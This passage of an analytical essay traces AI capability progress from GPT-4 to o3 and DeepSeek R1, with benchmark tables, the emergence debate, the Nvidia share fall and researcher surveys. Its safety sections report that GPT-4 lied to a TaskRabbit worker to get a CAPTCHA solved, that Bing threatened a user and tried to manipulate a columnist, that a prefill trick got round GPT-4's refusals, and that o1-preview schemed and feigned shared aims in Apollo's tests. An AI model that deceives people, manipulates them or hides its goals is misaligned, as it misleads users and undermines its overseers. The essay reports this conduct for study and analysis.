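so GPT-4 did slightly worse than the median new lawyer. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile, but his results give the 45th.) On the essays alone it was at the 15th percentile of those who passed.

Even the essay score is doubtful, although Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays had no official marking guide and reported no training as bar examiners. They compared its answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland that had no published marks.

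GPT-4 still comfortably passed an exam that GPT-3.5 had failed badly. By Martínez's figures for first-time takers, GPT-3.5 scored at the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd, a gain of 60 percentile points rather than the claimed 80. But percentiles exaggerate progress through the middle of a distribution, where most people score. A model halfway between the two, at about 255 points, would have been at roughly the 18th percentile, so the first half of the improvement in marks would add 16 percentile points and the second half 44.

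Readers should have learned little about whether machines could soon do legal work from the difference between the 62nd percentile and the 90th. Martínez points out that the exam doesn't cover the law of any particular state, that its multiple-choice questions don't resemble a lawyer's daily tasks, and that a model trained on a huge amount of text is in effect taking a closed-book exam with the book open. The 90% figure was salient because it is easy to understand what beating nine lawyers out of ten means. Martínez posted the first version of his correction in May 2023, two months after the launch.

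### Whether anyone can foresee new abilities

GPT-4's results bore on an existing dispute over emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. On WiC, a test of word meanings that GPT-3 had failed, even Chinchilla scored at chance. Brown and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3's design might be to blame for its failure, but the largest PaLM model, which was bigger and had broadly the same design, scored above chance.

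This encouraged believers in scaling, because a model's failure at a task was weak evidence that the next one would fail too. It also strengthened the worry, which GPT-3's arithmetic had already raised, about dangerous abilities that developers don't know to test for.

Six weeks after GPT-4's release, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Take a sum with a five-digit answer, and suppose that as models grow, the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. If the digits are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is the fifth power of that:

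0.5⁵ ≈ 3%, 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%, 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Scores on a test that accepts only complete answers stay near zero and then jump, whereas giving credit for each correct digit shows steady progress. OpenAI used the logarithm of the pass rate for a similar purpose, to make small improvements visible while the rate is still low.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their emergent tasks, they found that loss improved with model size even among models whose scores were still near chance. But they noted that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where no answer is partly correct, and that they could not tell from the loss at what size a jump would come. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that abilities remain unpredictable as long as nobody can say which scores will jump, or when. In practice, the whole answer also often has to be right.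 A program with one wrong line, for example, may not run.

Some of the apparent jumps result from having too few models to compare. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues observed that a steep but smooth curve looks like a sudden jump when it is drawn from only five models spread over a huge range of sizes. They compared many public models using a few summary measures of general ability drawn from standard tests, and four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent then followed smooth S-shaped curves. They could often use models that did only slightly better than guessing to forecast where a curve would start to rise steeply. They also predicted GPT-4's scores from weaker models, but more than a year after its release, so this shows that the scores were predictable in principle rather than that anybody had predicted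 them.

Other results are more mixed. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) describes programs trained to predict scores on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. They did well when they had seen results from similar tasks or related models, and worse otherwise. They often guessed too high, and sometimes predicted sudden abilities that never appeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) found that on certain tasks models improve only once their loss has fallen below a threshold, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not all. In one remaining case, researchers train the same model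 several times from different random starting points, and some copies acquire an ability while others don't.

The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which itself reports abrupt changes, says Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some real discontinuities might exist. In October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the question as contested. Overall performance has proved easier to forecast than most people assumed in 2022, and so have specific skills that weaker models already show to a small degree. There is much less evidence that anyone can forecast a skill before weaker models show any sign of it. GPT-4 should therefore have made an informed reader more confident that the next model would be better, but only slightly more confident about what it would be able to do.

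### Better refusals from GPT-4, threats from Bing

OpenAI also reported large improvements in behaviour. In its own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. Given a set of prompts designed to provoke offensive text, GPT-4 produced such text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Part of the training method was new to OpenAI's models. GPT-4 learned from human ratings and also from a second copy of itself, which checked each answer against written rules and rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

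Labenz had tested the model before most of this work. The first version had been trained only to satisfy the user. When he posed as a radical who wanted to stop AI, it eventually suggested assassination and named possible targets. A later "Safety" version refused a direct request for help with killing people, but complied if he wrote the first few words of a friendly reply for it. The launch version's training was harder to get round, though OpenAI acknowledged that determined users could still do it.

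His account shows that the model's capability and helpfulness did not make it harmless, and that OpenAI had to train for harmlessness separately. Anyone who had expected more intelligent systems to behave well without such training should have taken this as strong evidence against that view. It is weaker evidence about whether the training will keep working, because people could still judge the answers for themselves, as with InstructGPT.

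The public heard much more about a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to check whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money or other resources. During one task, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model, which the testers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had poor eyesight. OpenAI said it had hand-picked the examples in the system card. Overall, ARC found that the versions it tried were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources, although it had neither the final version nor permission to fine-tune the model for these tasks. The TaskRabbit story was real evidence that a model will lie when a lie serves its task, but ARC's less memorable overall finding had more bearing on how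 dangerous GPT-4 was.

By then the public had already seen a different version of GPT-4. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, five weeks before it confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. The chatbot told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, that he was a threat to it. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it declared that it loved him and tried to convince him that he was unhappy in his marriage. Anyone alarmed by Bing in February and again by GPT-4 in March risked counting the same evidence twice if they treated the two as unrelated systems.

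Bing's threats were weak evidence that it had hostile goals. A language model learns from a lot of fiction and online argument, and a long, provocative conversation can lead it to continue in the same style. The chatbot also had no obvious means of carrying out a threat. Suppose someone gave such an episode a 30% chance if AI is hard to align and a 20% chance if it is easy. Seeing it should have multiplied her odds that alignment is hard by 1.5, which would raise an estimate of 50% to 60%. Labenz had already seen the same model without its safety training, so his estimate should have changed less.

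Bing was stronger evidence that bad publicity would no longer deter the large companies. Microsoft kept its chatbot online, whereas Meta had taken Galactica down. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft responded to the chatbot's threats by limiting conversations to five exchanges.

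## o1 and the first reasoning models, 2024 and 2025

Progress among the best models paused after GPT-4. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI. Someone who had concluded in March 2023 that progress was about to accelerate should have been a little less sure by early 2024.

The next large improvement came from a new kind of training, used in o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. Anyone with an account could use ChatGPT, but OpenAI offered o1-preview only to selected developers and to paying subscribers, who could at first send it 30 messages a week. Most of the improvement was in competition mathematics, science and programming, which most people don't ask chatbots about. o1 was therefore broadly the reverse of ChatGPT, with more new information and less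 salience. However, earlier research had made part of o1 foreseeable, and o1-preview shows hardly any improvement on one of the two scales that researchers later built to compare models.

### Training a model to reason

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, started on its answer at once. o1 first writes a long chain of thought, which OpenAI hides from users. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it learned through reinforcement learning to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck. OpenAI did not explain how it rewarded the model. These are the scores for one attempt at each problem:

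| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a contest for the best American high-school mathematicians (% correct) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert questions in physics, chemistry and biology (% correct) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| MATH, competition mathematics (% correct) | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (percentile among human competitors) | 11 | 62 | 89 |
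| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects (% correct) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA questions, and o1 scored higher than they did. The company said this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. The headline scores came from a stronger model than the preview people tried in September. OpenAI released the stronger model in December.

Test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, explains only part of the gain. When OpenAI had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 9.3% to 13.4%. o1 scored 74% with one answer, 83% with the most common of 64, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000. Extra computation helped o1 much more because OpenAI had trained it to use that computation.

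OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the computation used in reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used per answer. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The computation axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by the same factor. If a tenfold increase added 15 percentage points, for example, going from 45% to 75% would take 100 times as much. The computation axes had no numbers, and the graphs covered a single test, so outsiders could not fit a scaling law as they had for GPT-3. They could still see that developers had a second way to improve models by spending more, besides training larger models on more text.

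The improvement was also narrow. In blind comparisons, OpenAI's trainers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

### What earlier research had made foreseeable

Researchers had known for years that a system can make up for less training by using more computation when it runs. Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex and found that ten times more training computation could replace about 15 times more computation during play. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended this work, then estimated similar trade-offs for language models. On most language tasks, they estimated that 10 to 100 times more computation per answer could replace about 10 times more training. On problems that need a sequence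 of steps, they estimated that 100 to 1,000 times more could replace about 100 times more training.

GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-3, not counting better algorithms. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded in July 2023 that GPT-4, given enough computation per answer, should be able to match a model larger than any then in existence, at least on some tasks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* later supported their estimate by comparing two models on GPQA Diamond whose training compute differed tenfold. The model with less training needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score (1.6 million versus 111,300).

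Two other papers, both from OpenAI, showed how to use the extra computation. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) had one model write many solutions to each problem and a second model, the *verifier*, pick the one it judged most likely to be right. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) trained a verifier to judge each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the verifier picked a correct one for 78% of a sample of problems from MATH. GPT-4o, answering once, solved only 60% in OpenAI's tests 16 months later.

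A model could also learn from its own successful reasoning. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. This is close to reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. In August 2024, five weeks before o1, Snell and colleagues published *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They found that a small model using more computation per answer could beat a model 14 times larger on problems the small model already solved some of the time. The extra computation helped very little on the hardest problems.

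A careful reader in the summer of 2024 could therefore have expected that models would soon use much more computation on each answer, that they would improve most at mathematics and programming, and that developers would train them on correct solutions the models had generated.

She could not have known whether such training would keep working as developers put more computation into it. Earlier methods had run into limits. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy started to fall once the search went beyond about 400 solutions per problem, because it turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. OpenAI had needed a penalty in InstructGPT to stop the model from exploiting its reward model. Checking final answers against a key avoids much of this, since a wrong answer fails however convincing the solution looks. But a model that never solves a hard problem gets no reward to learn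 from, and skill at problems with clear answers might not carry over to other tasks. Nobody outside the laboratories had shown a general language model improving steadily over a large amount of this training.

Suppose that before o1 she gave even odds to the claim that reinforcement learning on checkable answers would scale well. She thinks results like o1's had a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2024 if the claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. The results multiply her odds by 6 and raise her confidence to 86%. These numbers are also invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that lower the factor to 1.2, as in the ChatGPT example. The two factors concern different claims, though, and o1's factor could be close to 1 for the claim that larger models trained on more text will keep gaining broad abilities.

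### Safety evidence from o1

OpenAI had o1-preview reason about its safety rules before answering, and the model was harder to trick than GPT-4o. On a set of adversarial prompts called StrongREJECT, where the best score is 1, o1-preview scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. OpenAI also hoped to monitor the hidden reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating users. The company wrote that this would work only if the reasoning reflected what the model was really doing and had not been trained to look acceptable.

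Outside testers were less reassuring. The forum post *OpenAI o1* collected their findings on the day of the release. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that had tested GPT-4, could not, in the time it had, confidently put an upper limit on the models' abilities. Apollo Research, another tester, concluded that o1-preview was capable of simple *scheming*, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. In some tests the model pretended to share its developers' aims. Apollo had prompted it to misbehave, so the tests did not measure how often it would scheme otherwise. The results were new evidence that models were becoming capable of deception, but only weak evidence that they were inclined to it.

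### o3 and the ARC puzzles

OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December 2024. Its most discussed result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, which runs the test and is separate from the Alignment Research Center, reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times more computation. It added that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

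Observers had reasons to update less than the scores alone would justify. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. At the prices ARC Prize later used, o3 cost $26 per puzzle on the cheaper setting and $4,560 on the expensive one, while a person would solve one for about $5. ARC Prize did not consider o3 a general intelligence because it still failed some very easy tasks.

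The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, tuned for everyday products. It used less computation and had not trained directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one, so it kept about two-thirds of the earlier version's gain over GPT-4o under much more ordinary conditions. It scored less than 3% on a harder second set of puzzles that ARC Prize had published in March.

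ARC Prize saw o3 as evidence against scaling, arguing that more computation could not have produced these results from GPT-4 and that further progress would depend on new ideas. OpenAI's graphs suggest the opposite, that accuracy still rises smoothly as computation increases. The two interpretations rest on the same facts but differ on whether reinforcement learning on reasoning counts as a major new idea. It looks like a modest one, because its ingredients had been published two to three years earlier. But a forecaster who had counted only on larger models and more text was wrong about the method, even if her dates turned out well.

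ARC Prize also guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, guided by a second model, and relied on reasoning that human experts had written. A month later DeepSeek published its method for training R1, which had reached similar results to o1 without either. DeepSeek had first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with simple rules to check the answers. *Reasoning Models*, a set of study notes on DeepSeek's paper, reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and that the finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. R1 was about four points behind o1 on GPQA Diamond. Because others could copy DeepSeek's method, R1 confirmed the evidence that this training scales, which had until then come from one company that kept its method secret.

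### New ability or better elicitation

InstructGPT had mostly brought out what GPT-3 could already do, and some researchers came to suspect the same of reasoning models. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a probability *p* of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

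pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds.

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves one problem in 2% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 70% but lowers the second to zero, because the model has settled on an approach that never works on the second problem.

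| | One attempt, average | 256 attempts, average |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of solutions it tries. DeepSeek's researchers had reported a similar pattern in a February 2024 paper on mathematics, so this too was partly foreseeable.

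One reply was that many attempts allow lucky guesses. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, and found that the trained models kept their lead even with many attempts. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. After much longer training on more varied tasks, their small model solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt.

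Both sides may be right about different amounts of training. The dispute matters less in practice than it does for forecasts. A user with one question and no answer key can't use a model that is right once in 100 attempts, so for her the trained model has an ability that the base model lacks. But if reinforcement learning only draws out what a base model contains, its gains should eventually stop until developers train a better base model. An early ceiling now looks unlikely, since Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained a steady 14 points a year on the ECI from September 2024 to June 2026. However, base models also improved over that period, so the trend doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

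### The releases on two common scales

Each release so far has come with its own tests, but two later projects make it possible to compare the releases. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. METR's *time horizon* measures the length of task that a model can complete. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve for how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

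Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives figures on both scales:

| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | – | 9 seconds |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | 104.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 22 minutes |
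| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 minutes |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 27 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 91 minutes |

(METR's figure for GPT-3.5 comes from a version released in September 2023. Later editions of the ECI differ slightly and put o1 at 142.7.)

ChatGPT has no row because neither series gives it a separate entry. GPT-3.5, the base series behind it, had raised the ECI record by almost nine points in March 2022, from 110.0 for a model by Microsoft and Nvidia to 118.6. That jump was larger than GPT-4's a year later, and it came eight months before ChatGPT's release. Its exact size is uncertain, since the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122 and Epoch AI advises caution with scores before 2023.

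o1 stands out on this scale. The record rose by about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then by 12 in the next six months. METR's scale gives a less dramatic picture. o1-preview's horizon was only three minutes longer than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an update to Claude in October 2024 overtook it with 30 minutes. From GPT-3 to GPT-4 the horizon doubled about every six months, and from GPT-4 to o1 about every seven. Someone who cared mainly about whether AI could carry out long practical tasks had less to learn from o1 in September than someone who followed mathematics scores. The jump on this scale came later, when o3 more than doubled o1's horizon within four months.

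To test whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted the record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025 with one straight line, and then with two lines that meet at a bend. The best-fitting bend was on 8 April 2024, when progress rose from about 8 points a year to 15. The Bayes factor for two lines over one was 5.7, which would raise the probability of the two-line model from 50% to 85%. On METR's scale, Epoch AI dated a 40% acceleration to October 2024.

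The April date for the bend is a poor guide to its cause. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before o1 came out. But the bend was estimated by fitting two lines that have to meet, which can't represent a sudden jump, and a jump in late 2024 could have pulled the estimate earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. On three of four measures, this gave the best predictions, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. The fourth measure, a test of unusual programming tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

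The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Some of the speed-up may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* argues that developers had been raising their spending on reinforcement learning from a very low base, and that progress will probably slow once this training takes up a large share of their computation.

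Only the last of these releases came after METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and all of them came before Epoch AI introduced the ECI later that year. Researchers who design a measure afterwards already know which models impressed people and which tests separated them. *General capability*, an essay on such measures, compares the ECI to IQ, where a gain of 15 points doesn't mean the same thing at every level. It adds that test designers choose their questions partly in response to what current models can do. METR's oldest figures are also weaker because GPT-3 could not use the testing software without large changes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models and left GPT-3 out. The two scales are good enough to show that o1 contained more technical news than ChatGPT, but not how many times more.

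### DeepSeek and Nvidia's one-day fall

The dates around R1 make it an unusually good test of how much of the reaction was to new evidence. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek published its technical report on V3, the base model for R1. It reported that the main training run had taken 2.66 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and the later stages about 0.1 million. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, training cost about $5.6 million in total, not counting earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 without giving a cost figure for it. On Monday 27 January, as news reports repeated the December figure, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that point.

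The figure was less surprising to specialists than to journalists. By Epoch AI's estimates, V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's training computation and scored 7 points higher on the ECI. But V3 came out 21 months later, and if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as estimated in the review of Cotra's forecast, a seventh of the computation should have been enough to match GPT-4 by then. V3 was therefore ahead of the trend, but not by a huge margin. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote after the crash that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, far less than many people thought a leading model must cost.

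The simplest explanation for the month's delay is that most investors don't read technical reports. They learned the news through DeepSeek's app, which by 27 January had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart. The app was salient because it came from a little-known Chinese company, was free, and showed users its reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden. Finance researchers have found similarly delayed reactions to other old news.

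Yet R1 was also news. With V3, DeepSeek had shown that a company could build a good ordinary model cheaply. With R1, it showed that a company could turn such a model into a rival to o1 within about four months of OpenAI's preview. Epoch AI estimates that this took only about 18% more computation than V3. An investor could reasonably have ignored V3 and reacted to R1. On this account the delay was one week instead of one month, and that week had only four trading days before the crash because American markets were closed on 20 January.

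Investors may have spent part of that week waiting for R1 to be checked. DeepSeek had released the model's parameters, so outsiders could test it themselves, and by the weekend investors had many independent reports that it worked. Other news was also pushing Nvidia's share price up. On 21 January OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, and Nvidia's shares ended the week higher than before R1's release.

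It was also unclear whether cheaper training would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, because cheaper AI might attract so many new uses that developers would need more of them. A trader who thought the December report was harmless to Nvidia could still have sold on 27 January because he expected others to panic. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day, which is consistent with either a brief overreaction or investors still working out what the news meant. The cost figure was already public before 27 January, but a single fall in one share price can't show whether investors had missed it or had been waiting for R1, for independent tests or for one another.

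## How forecasts and surveys moved, 2016 to 2026

AI researchers' beliefs are on record only for the months when somebody surveyed them, whereas share prices reflect investors' views every trading day. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Forecasting sites, opinion polls and bond yields fill some of the gaps, though each reflects different people's views on a different question.

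### Four surveys of AI researchers

In its main question, AI Impacts asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to consider whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would use them, and to assume that no disaster interrupts science. It also asked about the *full automation of labour*, reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year by which the researchers' combined forecasts gave each a 50% chance.

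| Fieldwork | Researchers | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Main releases since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | – |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | GPT-3, InstructGPT, Chinchilla, PaLM |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | o1-preview, o1 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the first three surveys. AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in a preprint of the same paper that small code changes and better data cleaning moved it to 2060. AI Impacts published the fourth survey only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported its main figures.

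The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier over the six years that included GPT-3, then 13 years earlier over the next 14 months or so, which included ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2060 forecast came from researchers who answered between 12 June and 3 August 2022, after Chinchilla and PaLM, and in some cases after Minerva. Nearly everything that went into ChatGPT was already available to them, although the survey doesn't show how many had read the papers or tried the models.

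On the second question, the forecast date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by October 2023. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 narrower tasks, and researchers expected 15 of them later than they had in the 2016 survey. On most of these measures, researchers' timelines lengthened from 2016 to 2022 rather than slowly shortening.

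The shift in 2023 was much smaller for near-term abilities. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and on average the expected date moved one year earlier. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. These dates had less room to move earlier because researchers already expected most of the tasks within ten years. The year by which they saw a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027. Most of the change was therefore in how long researchers expected the later stages to take.

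Between the two surveys, Google and Anthropic also released chatbots, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models, and governments began to discuss regulation. The surveys can't separate the effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4 from those of these other events.

The fourth survey has a similar problem. OpenAI released the full o1 and announced o3 during that month, so researchers who answered at different times had seen different models. The results were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they don't measure how researchers reacted to R1 or to the later models of 2025 and 2026.

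### Whether the samples or the questions changed

In 2022 AI Impacts invited people who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, which accounts for much of the increase from 738 researchers to 2,778. Adding people who had always expected HLMI sooner can't explain much of the 13-year fall in the date, because 58% of the 2023 group had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that this subgroup's opinions were very similar to those of the whole group.

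Wording can't explain the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys either, because the questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Wording does have large effects in these surveys. AI Impacts asked half of the researchers in how many years they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away with the first version and 34 years away with the second, a gap larger than the whole shift between the two surveys. But AI Impacts used both versions in both years, and even 34 years is less than the 37 years from the combined answers of 2022. Among people who received the first version, the change between surveys was too large to put down to chance (p = 0.0001).

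Only 17% of those invited took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and the people who didn't answer might have held different views. AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the subject in its invitations to avoid mainly attracting people with strong opinions about the future of AI. Only about 8% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

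The comparison with December 2024 is less reliable. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports AI Impacts' warning that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the companies building the leading models, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to compile its list. The effect on the average date is unclear, but it could account for some of the five-year change.

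The headline year also depends on statistical choices. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers, averages the probabilities for each year, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and preferred the median probability to the average. For example, if three researchers give a 0%, 10% and 80% chance of HLMI by 2040, the average is 30% and the median is 10%. He also combined the questions about tasks and occupations, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. His 50% year was 2073, compared with 2047 for AI Impacts.

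Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was the better choice, so his result is mainly a warning against treating 2047 as what researchers believe. He found that reports of the survey had cited the HLMI date far more often than the much later date for full automation. The researchers also disagreed widely. When he combined the two questions, the middle half of researchers put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Even so, the dates for both questions fell from 2022 to 2023, and AI Impacts processed both surveys in the same way. The direction of the change is therefore much better established than its size.

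### The 2019 survey and the people who answered twice

AI Impacts surveyed a new group each time, so its results cannot show how many individuals changed their minds. The people who publish at these conferences change each year, and newcomers to the field may expect faster progress than the people they replace.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) compared some of the same people's forecasts from 2016 and 2019. In autumn 2019, about eight months before GPT-3, they surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and contacted everyone who had answered the 2016 survey. After exclusions, they could match 49 people's answers across both surveys. This group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2062 when asked in 2016, and by 2076 when asked in 2019.

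With so few people, the 14-year change was not statistically significant. It was slightly larger than the 2023 shift and in the opposite direction, which shows how far a small group's dates can move by chance. The 2023 HLMI date came from 1,714 people and is much more stable.

The 296 new respondents who answered the forecasting questions in 2019 put the 50% date at 2060. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with the same statistical method and got 2058. But they had asked the 2019 group about an easier target, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier target should have an earlier date, so researchers in 2019 may have expected slightly slower progress than those in 2016.

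Yet the researchers surveyed in 2019 had noticed the progress in language models. They gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 group had said 2059. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and its successors, may have caused the change. The 2019 group's forecast for general machine intelligence was still about the same as the 2016 group's.

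### Estimates of extinction

Researchers' estimates of the danger did not change in step with their timelines. AI Impacts asked them to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will one day exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 it has also asked directly how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity.

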